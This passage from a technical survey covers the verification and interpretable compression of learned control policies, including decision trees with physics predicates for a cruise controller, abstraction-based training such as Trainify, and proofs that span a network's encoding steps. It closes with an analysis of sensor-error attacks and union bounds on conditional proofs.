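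The same study tested penalty trees as a simpler repair, with one tree for each faulty decision. Each tree matches exactly one state, so the repair doesn't affect similar states. On Transport, 26 penalty trees left the share of unsafe start states in the test sample at 2.3 percent, while adjusting the leaf scores for the same 26 faults reduced it to zero. The verifier timed out on the policy with adjusted leaf scores, so that policy has not been proved safe. The policy never reached the goal in simulation, before or after the repair.

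### Restrictions on neural policies

Solvers for neural networks have similar restrictions. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) studied neural networks that control video streaming, radio resources and internet congestion. It checked single decisions, not whole runs, by comparing a policy's action in one state with its action in a slightly different state. For example, when the measured network speed rises slightly, the video policy should not lower the picture quality by three levels or more.

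The solvers can't easily handle a condition on "whichever action has the highest score". The program diffRL therefore lists every forbidden pair of actions and sends the solver a separate query for each. This list resembles the list of violations for y − x = 3, but it is much shorter because it covers actions instead of state values. The video policy has six quality levels and needs six queries for the property above. A radio policy with 30 actions needs 105 queries.

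Marabou, one of the three solvers, couldn't check the video policy because that network first processes its six groups of inputs separately, which Marabou doesn't support. This restricts only the network's format, since an engineer could in principle rewrite the separate parts as one large layer in which most weights are zero. Aurora, the congestion policy, needed a more serious change because its original neurons used a smooth function that many solvers don't accept. Zangooei and colleagues instead used a version retrained with simpler neurons, which performed comparably.

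Halving the number of neurons per layer in the video policy, from 128 to 64, also reduced the number of undecided queries by about 45 percent and left the policy's reward nearly unchanged.

Undecided queries also became more common as the checks covered more of the input range. For the video policy, the solvers settled most queries within the ten-minute limit when each input could vary over the middle 60 or 80 percent of its range, but they left many more undecided at 100 percent. Nineteen of the policy's inputs can vary (the other six list the quality levels, which the study assumes are all available). Because the percentages apply to each input separately, the 80 percent checks covered only 1.4 percent of all input combinations, and the 60 percent checks covered 0.006 percent.

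With each of Aurora's nine inputs limited to 70 percent of its range, all three solvers proved all three of its properties. Those limits cover about 4 percent of the possible input combinations, though perhaps a larger share of the situations that occur in practice. Over the full ranges, Gurobi found violations of all three properties, while Marabou and one other solver returned no result.

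## A cruise controller as a decision tree with physics predicates

Veritas and policy predicate abstraction can't use a nonlinear predicate such as d ≥ v²/2a. A program that only rewrites a finished controller in a shorter form doesn't need a solver, so it can use any formula a computer can evaluate. One such program is dtControl, an open-source tool that turns large controller tables into decision trees. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) added a way for experts to supply their own formulas. Its main example is a car that must not run into the car in front.

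### From a table to eleven nodes

The state consists of the car's speed, the front car's speed and the gap between them. In each one-second step, either car can speed up by 2 metres per second, hold its speed or slow down by 2. The car must keep the gap above a threshold and, as a secondary aim, follow as closely as it can.

Uppaal Stratego, a program that computes controllers from a model and a specification, produced a controller that is safe by construction. This controller is permissive, meaning it assigns each state a non-empty set of allowed actions rather than a single one. The most permissive controller allows every safe action, so allowing any other would make a violation possible. This kind of controller suits an emergency braking system, which should leave the driver free to do anything that isn't dangerous.

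The controller was a table with one line per state, far too large to read or to store on a small embedded chip. Engineers often compress such tables into binary decision diagrams, the graphs of tests on binary digits that Schubert and Höller use to store sets of states. Every path tests the digits in the same order. The diagram leaves out tests that make no difference and stores identical parts only once, so separate branches can rejoin, unlike in a tree.

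| Form of the controller | Size |
|---|---|
| Table | 418 MB, about 300,000 lines |
| Binary decision diagram | 1,448 nodes |
| Decision tree from standard algorithms | 987 nodes |
| Decision tree with physics predicates | 11 nodes |
| Decision tree with one action per state | 3 nodes |

Two of these sizes may not be comparable with the rest. The figure of 1,448 also appears in a list of diagrams for controllers cut down to one action per state, so a diagram of the full permissive controller could be larger. The 11-node tree is for a model with speed limits of −6 and 14. *Learning Algebraic Predicates for Explainable Controllers* (Jüngermann, 2021), a thesis on the same tool, gives limits of −10 and 20 for the model behind the other figures. But the thesis also compares trees for a single version of the model, with 320,523 states. The tree with single-variable tests has 869 nodes and the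 one with physics predicates has 11, which is about as large a difference.

### Deriving the predicates

To decide whether the car may accelerate, the controller has to consider the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can from now on. The appendix of the dtControl 2.0 paper starts from the equation of motion for the gap d:

new d = d + (v_f − v_o)·t + ½(a_f − a_o)·t²

Here v_f and a_f are the front car's speed and acceleration, v_o and a_o are the controlled car's, and t is the time in seconds. The controlled car accelerates for one second and then brakes until both cars are at minimum speed, after which the gap no longer changes. If that final gap is above the threshold, accelerating is safe. The cars can reverse, so the minimum speed is negative and stopping the controlled car isn't enough.

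The calculation is shorter if speeds are measured from the minimum. Let f and o be the amounts by which the front car and the controlled car exceed the minimum speed. A car that brakes from o covers o²/4 metres more than it would have covered at minimum speed. The front car therefore gains f²/4 metres. The controlled car gains o + 1 metres during its second of acceleration and (o + 2)²/4 while braking, or o²/4 + 2o + 2 in total. Repeating the calculation for the other two actions gives three final gaps:

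- accelerate, then brake: d + f²/4 − o²/4 − 2o − 2
- hold speed, then brake: d + f²/4 − o²/4 − o
- brake at once: d + f²/4 − o²/4

Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second and the minimum speed is −10, so f and o are both 20. The squares cancel, and the final gap is d − 42 if the car accelerates, d − 20 if it holds its speed and d if it brakes. If at least 6 metres must remain, the car may accelerate when the current gap is at least 48 metres and hold its speed when it is at least 26. Below 26 metres it has to brake. For a stationary obstacle and a minimum speed of zero, the formula for holding speed gives the earlier braking car's predicate, d ≥ v²/2a + v, with the required gap added to the right-hand side.

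The tree needs only the first two formulas, since braking is safe in every state the controller covers. Its other three tests deal with the minimum and maximum speeds, at which some actions aren't available. Tests on single variables have to approximate the curved boundaries in small steps, for the same reason the tree for x ≥ y needed 19 leaves.

The specification includes the gap threshold but not the two formulas. An expert derived the formulas by working out what the model's equations imply many seconds ahead.

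### How the tool chooses a split

dtControl builds a tree from the top. If all states at a node have the same set of allowed actions, the node becomes a leaf. Otherwise the tool tries many predicates, picks the one that best separates the states by their allowed actions, and repeats the process on both sides.

The usual score is entropy, which measures how mixed a group of states is. It is the sum of −p·log₂(p) over the different sets of allowed actions, where p is the share of states in the group with a given set. The tool scores a split by averaging the entropies of its two sides, weighted by their numbers of states, and lower is better. If the car must brake in 50 states and may do anything in 50 others, the entropy before splitting is 1. A test on speed that leaves 40 of one kind and 10 of the other on each side scores 0.72, while a physics formula that separates the two kinds completely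 scores 0.

Experts can influence the choice by giving each method of generating predicates a priority between 0 and 1. The tool divides each predicate's score by its method's priority. With a priority of ½, a complicated linear test that scores 0.4 counts as 0.8, and the tool picks the speed test instead. The tool tries predicates with priority 0 only when all others have failed to split the states, so an expert can give the automatic predicates priority 0 to make the tool always try a few handwritten formulas first. A formula may also contain unknown coefficients, which the tool fills in from a list or by fitting a curve. Alternatively, the expert can see every candidate's score and choose each split by hand.

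The tool can still test the raw variables, and it keeps splitting until the tree matches the table exactly. The physics predicates therefore can't remove any behaviour, unlike features that replace the raw variables.

### Safe at three nodes, but useless

The 3-node tree comes from an option that Ashok and colleagues call determinization, which drops some of the allowed actions to make the tree smaller. The tool stops splitting a node once all its states share an allowed action. In the cruise model, braking is safe except at minimum speed, where the car can't slow down further, so the tree only needs to test for minimum speed. The car then slows down until it reaches that speed. It never hits the car in front, but it ends up driving backwards because the minimum speed is negative.

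Many of the smallest trees in this line of work are small because they drop allowed actions. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the tool, reported trees with fewer than ten tests on 5 of 10 case studies after determinization. The next table compares determinized trees, most of them from dtControl 2.0, with the smallest exact trees in Jüngermann's experiments. An exact tree needs at least one leaf for each different set of allowed actions, so k sets require at least 2k − 1 nodes.

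| Controller | States | Exact, single-variable tests | Exact, quadratic tests | Minimum for an exact tree | One action per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 271 | 253 | 169 | 169 | 7 |
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 17,297 | 49 | 49 | 7 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 6,339 | 3,787 | 475 | 123 |
| Cruise control | 320,523 | 869 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Power converter | 593,089 | 265 | 129 | 5 | 5 |

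In four of the five cases, the tree with one action per state is smaller than any exact tree could be, whatever predicates the exact tree used. So the number of nodes alone doesn't show whether a set of predicates is good.

Determinization is harmless if safety is the only requirement. If the controller also has to reach a goal, determinization may keep an action that leaves the system where it is and drop the one that makes progress. For the cruise controller, Jüngermann suggests always keeping the largest safe acceleration, which preserves the aim of following closely.

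The 11-node tree is two nodes larger than the minimum because two of its leaves allow the same actions, holding speed and braking. One leaf applies when the car is at maximum speed, and the other applies when accelerating would be unsafe. Jüngermann argues against merging them because a reader would want to know which reason applies.

### A bug in the model

Ashok and colleagues report that the 11-node tree was readable enough for them to discover a bug in the original model. They don't describe the bug, but it may be a flaw that Jüngermann found in the same model.

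The car's sensor had a range of 200 metres. With the front car 150 metres ahead, both cars could drive at full speed, but the controlled car had to slow down as the gap approached 200 metres, because the model allowed the front car to leave the sensor's range and a new car to appear at 200 metres with any speed, including full reverse. If the controlled car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the minimum speed is −10, then o is 30 and f is 0 in the braking formula, so the final gap is 200 − 225 = −25 metres and the cars collide. Jüngermann changed the minimum speed to −6 and the sensor range to 250 metres, which leaves a final gap of 81 metres.

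The original controller was safe in the model, so a safety proof would not have revealed this flaw. Someone had to notice that the car was slowing down for no sensible reason, which is much easier when reading eleven nodes than 300,000 lines.

The small tree did not, however, reduce the work of proving safety. Uppaal Stratego had to compute the whole controller before dtControl could start, and the tree is safe because it reproduces that controller. The case is therefore evidence only about size and readability. None of these studies tried to prove the 11-node tree safe separately. Such a proof might be fairly easy, because "braking at once leaves a large enough final gap" is an inductive invariant that someone could check in a theorem prover without the table.

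### Generating predicates from the equations of motion

Jüngermann first tried to automate the expert's derivation. The program started with two general equations, v = at and d = ½at² + vt, and nine quantities from the model, such as the two speeds and the length of a time step. In each round it substituted quantities into the equations and added or subtracted the results. Deriving the expert's predicate would have taken seven rounds. The first round produced 3,604 formulas, and Jüngermann estimated that the second would produce about 10¹⁸.

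The program also had no good way to measure which formulas were worth keeping. The expert's predicate is a sum of several distances. It separates the states perfectly, but each distance alone separates them badly. Some formulas also had the right value but no physical meaning here. The difference between the two cars' accelerations is −2 − 2 = −4, but the meaningless sum of two braking rates is also −4.

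The unfinished search still helped, giving a tree of 395 nodes with the 3,604 formulas from the first round. A version without sums and differences could run for two rounds and produced 10,568 formulas. Its tree had 269 nodes, compared with 369 for a tree using linear tests found by a standard method. But building trees with the largest set of formulas took more than twelve hours instead of one minute. Jüngermann points out that the formulas may have helped because they describe the physics or because there were so many of them. A test with the same number of random formulas could have distinguished between the two explanations.

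### Learning predicates from the controller's table

The second approach does not use the physics. *Algebraically explainable controllers* (Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger, 2023), a later journal article, presents it, and the thesis contains the details. The approach uses support vector machines, which separate two groups of points with a flat boundary that leaves the widest margin on both sides. To allow curved boundaries, the program adds the squares and products of the three variables, giving nine terms in total. A flat boundary in these nine terms is a quadratic formula in the original three variables.

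The first formulas had up to 25 terms, partly because the table contained four irrelevant variables. The program drops variables that make no difference, sets coefficients to zero where retraining can compensate, and rounds the rest as long as every state stays on the correct side. For the version of the model with a minimum speed of −6, it found that the car may accelerate if

d − 0.25·v_o² + 0.25·v_f² − 5·v_o + 3·v_f > 19.5

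This is the formula for accelerating derived above, with a required final gap of more than 5.5 metres. The program also found the formula for holding speed, and its tree had 11 nodes, the same number as the expert's.

However, one of the five tests in this tree is −0.333·d·v_o + v_f ≤ 9, which multiplies a distance by a speed and has no obvious meaning. An expert would be unlikely to write it this way. The tree uses it only at the minimum speed of −6, where it amounts to 2d + v_f ≤ 9 and correctly determines whether the car may speed up again.

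The tree's size also depended on how the tool chose among its predicates. With quadratic formulas available, the tree for this model had 11, 25, 37 or 353 nodes, depending on the formulas' priority and the score for splits. The 11-node tree required a low priority and a new score that favours tests that completely separate one set of allowed actions from the rest. Jüngermann developed these settings mainly on the cruise model, and the low priority helped on only two of the other case studies.

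Across the 28 case studies, the quadratic formulas gave a tree no larger than the best linear one in 25 cases and less than half its size in 8. They reached the minimum size for an exact tree in 10 cases, compared with 2 for linear tests. Some of these trees are still hard to read. For example, the 49-node tree for heating ten rooms has predicates with up to 35 terms.

So a useful predicate doesn't have to come from an expert or from the text of a specification. But the program relied heavily on the table of every safe action in every state, which Uppaal Stratego had computed from the model and the specification. Someone still training a policy usually has no such table.

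### Predicates in decision diagrams

Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, tested how much of the size difference between trees and binary decision diagrams is due to the predicates. They had dtControl learn an ordinary tree, then built a decision diagram from the tree's tests, such as temperature ≤ 19. A conventional diagram tests binary digits instead, and can need five tests, one for each digit, to make that comparison.

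The new diagrams still store identical parts only once, but the fixed order of tests can create impossible branches, such as "load ≥ 2, but not load ≥ 1". The program removes these branches, looks for a better order and simplifies the diagram further by ignoring states that the controller's table doesn't contain.

On average, the new diagrams closed 88 percent of the gap in size between conventional diagrams and trees, where 100 percent would make them as small as the trees. The average covers 22 of the 25 controllers, because Chakraborty and colleagues left out three for which the tree was larger than the conventional diagram and the new diagram was smaller than both. Recalculating from their table shows that 88 percent is a geometric mean and that it is pulled down by two controllers for which the conventional diagram was the smallest of the three forms. The other 20 average about 99 percent.

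The cruise controller needed 2,115 decision nodes as a conventional diagram, 493 as a tree and 476 as a predicate diagram, not counting the nodes that hold the actions. Replacing binary digits with simple thresholds made the controller more than four times smaller, while sharing identical parts saved only another 3 percent. For the ten heated rooms, by contrast, sharing made the diagram 25 times smaller than the tree. Chakraborty and colleagues used only single-variable predicates because they are easier to read. The tree with physics predicates has five tests, so for this controller two well-chosen formulas reduced the size far more than a better data structure did.

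### Searching for the best tree

All these tools choose one split at a time and can miss a smaller or better tree. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) describes a program that instead searches through every tree up to a given size. The user supplies the thresholds for each variable, a set of start states and a simulator without random events. The program runs the candidate trees in the simulator and returns the one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps or, when the task is to balance a pole, keeps it up the longest. If several trees do equally well, it returns the smallest. It doesn't need a finished controller or the equations of motion.

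With |P| predicates and |A| actions, the number of trees of a given shape with n tests grows as |P|ⁿ · |A|ⁿ⁺¹. Using 20 thresholds per variable instead of 5 multiplies that number by 64 for trees with three tests and by 16,384 for trees with seven, the most a tree of depth three can have.

The program avoids running many of these trees. Suppose a tree tests whether x ≥ 1, and the smallest value of x that passed the test during the run was 2.3. Changing the threshold to 2 would lead to the same run, so the program skips 2 and tries 3 next. On a pole-balancing task with trees of depth two, this reduced the number of trees it had to run from 2.2 million to 49,000.

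More predicates still made the search much slower in most cases. In a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, going from 5 to 20 thresholds per variable raised the average search time for trees of depth three from 6 to 446 seconds. For pole balancing, the time rose from 102 seconds with 5 thresholds to 1,420 seconds with 10, then fell to 10 seconds with 15, because a finer grid sometimes contains a perfect tree that the program finds early.

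The tree is optimal only for the given thresholds, size limit and start states. It may still be poor if the thresholds are badly placed, and the result doesn't cover start states that the program never simulated. An expert's formula could make the search take much less computation if it allowed a good tree with two tests instead of seven. Demirović and colleagues used only thresholds on single variables, but their shortcut should also work for a computed quantity such as the cruise controller's final gap.

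An exhaustive search can also show that a set of predicates is inadequate, which a failed training run can't. If the search finds no tree that meets the specification, then no tree within the size limit that uses those predicates works from all the chosen start states.

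## Networks trained on abstract states

dtControl compresses a finished controller. A group at East China Normal University instead made the inputs coarse before training began. They cut the state space into cells and let the network see only which cell the state was in. The cells come from an ordinary grid, not from the specification, so the results show what a coarse input does by itself. They also test the earlier argument about shared predicates, because the policy and the verifier use the same groups of states.

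### One action per cell

*Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. One of its examples is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to swing back and forth in a valley to get up the right-hand hill. The state is the car's position and velocity. Suppose the state space is divided into cells 0.2 wide in position and 0.02 wide in velocity. A car at position 0.19 with velocity 0.01 is then in the cell with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, and the network receives those four bounds instead of the exact state. The rest of the training algorithm stays the same.

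All states in a cell are indistinguishable to the network, so the verifier can run the network once per cell and treat it as a black box. The verifier then works out where the chosen action can lead. *Trainify*, the 2022 follow-up by Jin, Tian and colleagues, illustrates this with the same cell and a push of 0.001 to the right. The next position is the old position plus the velocity, which ranges from 0 to 0.22. The next velocity is v + 0.001 − 0.0025·cos(3p), where p is the old position and v the old velocity, and it ranges from −0.0015 to 0.0189. (The paper prints −0.0035 to 0.0165, apparently an arithmetic slip.) These ranges overlap four cells, so the verifier records a transition to each.

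Repeating this from the start cells produces a finite graph. A model checker can search this graph and can also check properties other than safety, such as "the car always reaches the hilltop eventually".

As with other abstractions, the graph covers every real run but may contain extra ones. In the example, one of the four successors is the original cell. The graph therefore allows the car to stay there forever, and the hilltop property fails even if every real run reaches the top. Such loops are hardest to remove where the car reverses direction, because its position barely changes there. Its velocity changes by at most 0.0035 per step, so the velocity cells have to be narrower than that.

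### The first proofs

Jin and colleagues tested four tasks in 2021 and stopped each check after ten million cells. The table gives the results without disturbances.

| Task | Property | Cells visited | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Angle stays within 90 degrees | 1,100 | 2 seconds | Proved |
| Pendulum | Whenever the angle is zero or negative, the turning speed later reaches zero or more | 1,100 | 2 seconds | Not proved |
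| Mountain Car | Car reaches the hilltop | 1.3 million | 19 minutes | Proved |
| Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) | Pole and cart stay within limits | 10 million | 4.1 hours | Unfinished |
| Four-car platoon | No collisions | 10 million | 6 hours | Unfinished |

According to the paper, the last two properties hold on the part of the state space that the program checked, but this isn't a proof. The paper attributes the failed pendulum property to an extra path in the graph.

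The finished proofs also cover few starting states. The Mountain Car grid has about 25 billion cells. The verifier visited only 1.3 million of them, partly because the car had to start between −0.5001 and −0.5. The standard task allows starts from −0.6 to −0.4, a range 2,000 times as wide. The pendulum started within 0.01 radians of upright, so the proof doesn't cover swinging it up from below.

The networks eventually earned about as much reward as ordinary ones on all four tasks, provided the grid was fine enough. On the pendulum task, they did equally well with all three grids tested. On Cartpole, they earned much less reward than ordinary networks when the cells were 0.01 wide in all four variables, but narrowing the cells to 0.001 for the pole's angle alone nearly closed the gap.

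In a further Cartpole experiment, the safety property failed with three of the four grids, and the check had not finished with the finest. Jin and colleagues then relaxed the limit on the pole's angle from 12 degrees to about 12.6, and the verifier proved the new property with two of the grids. Relaxing the limit is reasonable if the original had some slack, but the new property is a weaker guarantee.

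### Splitting cells and training again

Choosing a grid by trial and error is tedious, so Trainify automates it. The program trains a network on coarse cells and checks it against the required properties. If a property fails, the program splits the cells where it failed, resumes training with the new cells and checks again. It stops when the verifier has proved every property.

Halving a cell along each of n variables would produce 2ⁿ new cells, so Trainify splits only along the variables that the property mentions. For the hilltop property, it splits the example cell into two cells, each 0.1 wide in position and with the same range of velocities as the original. The specification influences the network's inputs only at this step.

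The rule can miss the variable that matters. In the braking car example, the failure condition includes distance but not speed. If a cell contains speeds from 16 to 20 metres per second, a safe policy must brake at 60 metres throughout that range, although a car travelling at 16 metres per second needs only 41.6 metres. Splitting the distances further doesn't help. In Mountain Car, splitting positions doesn't remove the loops at the turning points, so the velocity cells must be narrow from the start.

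Trainify also doesn't check whether a counterexample is real. Jin and colleagues explain that this would require knowing the exact start state, which can't be determined from the cells. They accept the extra rounds of training because finer cells tend to improve performance.

Trainify was compared with ordinary training followed by Verisig 2.0, a verifier that bounds a network's output over whole regions of states. B1 and B2 are small nonlinear test systems, and Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm. Higher rewards are better, and times are in seconds per round.

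| Task and property | Hidden layers × neurons | Reward, Trainify | Reward, ordinary | Check, Trainify | Check, Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, reaches hilltop | 2 × 16 | −112 | −116 | 27 | 46 |
| Mountain Car, reaches hilltop | 2 × 200 | −110 | −111 | 29 | 3,709 |
| Pendulum, stays within 90 degrees | 3 × 128 | −131 | −133 | 1 | Not applicable |
| Cartpole, stays within limits | 3 × 64 | 500 | 500 | 3,266 | Not applicable |
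| B1, reaches target | 2 × 20 | −120 | −120 | 89 | 5 |
| B1, reaches target | 2 × 100 | −117 | −118 | 66 | 28 |
| B2, reaches target | 2 × 20 | −29 | −26 | 1 | Undecided |
| B2, reaches target | 2 × 100 | −27 | −24 | 1 | Undecided |
| Tora, stays in range | 3 × 100 | 50 | 50 | 1,132 | 1,271 |
| Tora, stays in range | 3 × 200 | 50 | 50 | 1,242 | 6,829 |

The effect of the shared cells is clearest in the Mountain Car rows. Verisig took about 80 times as long to check the larger network as the smaller one, while Trainify took almost the same time for both. As expected from the argument about shared predicates, this gain doesn't require inputs from the specification. Trainify's checking time depends mainly on the number of cells. Cartpole took nearly an hour per check even with a fairly small network, and its proof covers only a limited number of steps. On B1, Trainify was slower than Verisig.

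On B2, the Trainify networks earned slightly less reward, but none of them missed the target in simulation, while the ordinary networks missed it 27 and 23 times.

The same group (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) soon tried the method without the loop in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*. They put a fixed grid in front of the network and merged neighbouring boxes during the check to keep the number of boxes small. Their program verified all 28 of its networks. Polar, a verifier for ordinary networks, verified 24 of 28 ordinary counterparts, and Verisig verified 11 of the 14 it could handle. On one task, for networks with four layers of 200 neurons, the grid-based check took 8 seconds on a single core, compared with 157 for Polar and 1,443 for Verisig. With small networks and fine grids, however, Polar was often faster. The networks differed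 between tools, so these results compare whole approaches rather than verifiers.

### What retraining costs

Splitting a cell in Trainify changes the network's inputs, whereas adding a predicate in policy predicate abstraction leaves the policy unchanged. After a split, the network receives bounds, such as 0 and 0.1, that may not have appeared in its training, and it has to learn how to act on them. This training also changes weights that all the cells share, so the network may start to act differently in cells that caused no problems before. The verifier then has to rebuild the graph and check every property again.

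Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, measured the extra training this requires while comparing Trainify with their own program, Reintrainer. Reintrainer leaves the inputs unchanged and adds penalties to the reward based on how badly the network violates a property. They tested seven networks on the six Trainify tasks. Trainify took 2 to 40 times as long as ordinary training for six of the networks and was faster for one, on B2. Part of the extra time went to verification, but Trainify also needed more practice. On the pendulum it used 800,000 simulator steps, compared with 5,000 for ordinary training. On Tora, where both used the same training settings, it used about 15 times as many steps. The extra steps are easy to run in a simulator but not on a real robot.

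Trainify's results were also worse in the retest than in the 2022 study. Its final networks and the ordinary networks both failed the chosen properties on Mountain Car, Cartpole and Tora, while Reintrainer's networks passed on all six tasks. On the pendulum, Trainify's average reward was −329, compared with −143 for ordinary training.

Yang and colleagues blame the failures on Trainify's reliance on splitting, which doesn't discourage bad actions. This explanation fits Mountain Car and Cartpole, where the properties they tested forbid particular actions, such as accelerating left when the car is already moving fast to the right at the bottom of the valley. Trainify's own properties for these tasks were different. The Tora failure is harder to explain, because the property closely resembles the one that both Trainify and Verisig proved in 2022, and no violations occurred during training. A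 different time horizon or a less precise check could explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues developed a rival program, but their retest is still a reason not to treat the 2022 rewards and proofs as typical.

### Repairing a policy without starting over

Later work tries to limit how much of the policy has to change. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems*, a 2025 paper on battery charging, divides the problem among eight separately trained networks after the first check fails. If a later check fails in one region, the designers can refine that region without changing the others. In the experiments, one refinement was enough.

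Kresse and colleagues don't retrain at all. Their program, ReachECO, searches backwards from a failed check for an earlier cell in which a different action would avoid the failure. Their controllers are Boolean circuits, so the program can change the action in that cell without affecting other cells. It then resumes the check at the earliest affected step. The main difficulty is that two failures may require different actions in the same cell. The program then has to look for another combination of repairs. ReachECO repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, docking and a car moving in two dimensions.

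Training can also determine the cells. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees, whose leaves already serve as cells. When a check fails, the program traces the failure back a number of steps and trains further from the states there. In a version of Mountain Car with continuous forces, this turned unsafe policies into ones proved safe in 53 of 60 runs. Each proof covers 200 steps and every standard start position, whereas the related proofs cited in the paper cover 15 to 30 percent of the positions.

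On Cartpole, which remains harder, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, out of a target of 200. One policy with nearly the maximum reward was provably safe for only 27 steps.

Other methods keep the raw inputs. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes certified training, which makes networks easier to verify by including the verifier's bounds in the training objective.

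### Disturbed inputs and hostile sensors

Jin and colleagues also argue that cells make a network more robust to random disturbances and attacks. A small error often leaves the state in the same cell, so the action doesn't change. They tested this by adding 200 levels of Gaussian noise to the states, with 20 runs at each level. Under moderate noise, the Trainify networks lost reward more slowly than the ordinary ones. They didn't test deliberately chosen errors, which can have a much larger effect.

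Suppose the cells are 0.1 wide and a sensor can be wrong by up to 0.01. A sensor error can then move any state within 0.01 of an edge into a neighbouring cell. If states are spread evenly, this applies to 20 percent of them. With four variables, an attacker who controls the errors can change the cell in 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59 percent of cases. Random errors spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01 would change it in only 5 percent of cases with one variable and 19 percent with four. Testing with random noise can therefore make the network look considerably safer against an attacker than it is.

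Neighbouring cells often have the same action, but where the action differs, it can change abruptly. For example, suppose a controller should apply a force of twice the position. Without cells, an error of 0.01 in the position changes the force by 0.02, while with cells 0.1 wide, the force changes in jumps of 0.2. Random errors up to that size change the force by 0.01 on average in both cases. An attacker who always picks the worst error changes it by 0.02 without cells and by 0.04 on average with them. The noise results may have been better than this example suggests because the ordinary networks varied their actions more than the tasks required.

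An attacker can also wait for a state near the edge of a cell, which comes up about once every five steps even with one variable, and interfere only when an error would cause a harmful action. If the attacker can send any reading, the state doesn't have to be near an edge, because a false reading from any cell will produce that cell's action.

Smaller cells weaken the protection further. Halving the cell width to 0.05 raises the two figures from 20 to 40 percent and from 59 to 87 percent. In the 2021 Mountain Car proofs, the position cells were 0.00001 wide, so an error of 0.01 would shift the reading by 1,000 cells.

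A proof against bounded errors is still possible if the verifier explicitly includes the errors. The 2021 study did this for disturbances to the car's motion by enlarging the range of possible next states. With position disturbances of up to 0.0001, the Mountain Car check grew from 1.3 to 3.9 million cells and from 19 to 62 minutes. The proof covers a car that gets pushed off course, but not one that misreads its position and picks the wrong action. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) takes a similar approach without cells, training a controller against bad disturbances and then verifying it for every disturbance within set limits.

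To cover false readings, the verifier would have to consider the network's action for every cell that the sensor might report. With four variables and errors smaller than a cell, the sensor might report up to 3⁴ = 81 different cells for each true cell. The graph would have many more transitions, but the verifier would still need to run the network only once per cell.

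## Predicates computed from images by a learned model

Once the position and speed are known, a few lines of code can compute the grid cells of the previous section and most of the predicates before them. Nobody can write such code for "a pedestrian is ahead", so a car has to estimate that predicate from a camera image with a predicate extractor, usually a neural network trained on examples. A proof about the policy then holds only while the estimates are right, so its value depends on how often they are wrong and on whether the extractor has learned the predicate it is named after.

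### From the network's numbers to the world

A milder form of the problem arises even without a camera. Solvers such as Marabou prove statements about the numbers that go into and come out of a network, whereas engineers want a statement about cars and roads. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, call the missing link the embedding gap. (Vehicle is also the name of their tool, a language for specifying what a network must do inside a larger program.)

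In their account, a program needs a function that nobody can write by hand, so it calls a network instead. An encoding step turns meaningful quantities into the network's inputs, and a decoding step turns its outputs back into meaningful quantities. The safety proof then has three parts:

1. The trained network has a certain property, stated in terms of its own numbers.
2. Any network with that property, placed between the encoding and decoding steps, behaves acceptably in real units.
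3. Any component that behaves acceptably in this sense keeps the whole program safe.

The example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and the push can change by up to 1 metre per step between consecutive steps. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25 metres. The network reads the current measurement x and the previous one y, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways speed.

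Daggitt and colleagues proved the third part in Agda, a program that checks proofs written by people. The proof requires c + 2x − y to stay between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both measurements are within 3.25 metres of the centre. The 1.25 can be derived by hand. If the car was at q and is now at p, it will next be at 2p − q, plus the controller's change c, plus any change in the wind. Using the measurements x and y for p and q introduces an error of up to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres, because p counts twice. The wind can add 1 metre. The car's next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which keeps it within the edge of the road.

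The second part is a change of units. The encoding step rescales distances between −4 and 4 metres to numbers between 0 and 1, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. Vehicle translates the requirement automatically, and Marabou then proves the first part by showing that no permitted input violates it.

The proof depends on the sensor's accuracy. If the error could reach 0.5 metres, the three terms would add up to 3.75 metres and the proof would fail. Engineers could repair it by training the network to a stricter limit of 0.5 instead of 1.25, over a slightly wider range of measurements, but no limit would be strict enough if the error could reach two thirds of a metre.

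A pedestrian detector has no counterpart to the 0.25 metres. Daggitt and colleagues say Vehicle isn't easy to apply to computer vision at present because that field lacks clear criteria for correctness. The first part of the proof would have to cover every image that shows a pedestrian, and nobody has a formula for that set of images. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual substitute, a small region around each image in the training set. Most new photographs would lie outside all of those regions.

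The chain also assumes that the verified network is the one that runs in the car. Verifiers usually analyse a converted copy of the network and calculate with exact real numbers, while the car's computer rounds. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6 percent difference in accuracy between platforms for a complete image recognition system, including camera noise and image processing. Vehicle catches the simplest mismatch by storing a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof stops working if someone later retrains the network.

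### What a conditional proof is worth

Suppose a proof shows that a policy is safe as long as its five predicates are right at every step, and each predicate has a 1 percent chance of being wrong at each step. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong at a given step is at most the sum of the five chances, 5 percent, however the errors are related. Adding up the steps in the same way limits the chance of any error to 50 percent over ten steps and 100 percent over twenty. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes twenty steps in two seconds, and from then on the bound gives no information.

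The true chance depends on how the errors cluster:

| How the errors are related | Chance of a wrong input within 20 steps |
|---|---|
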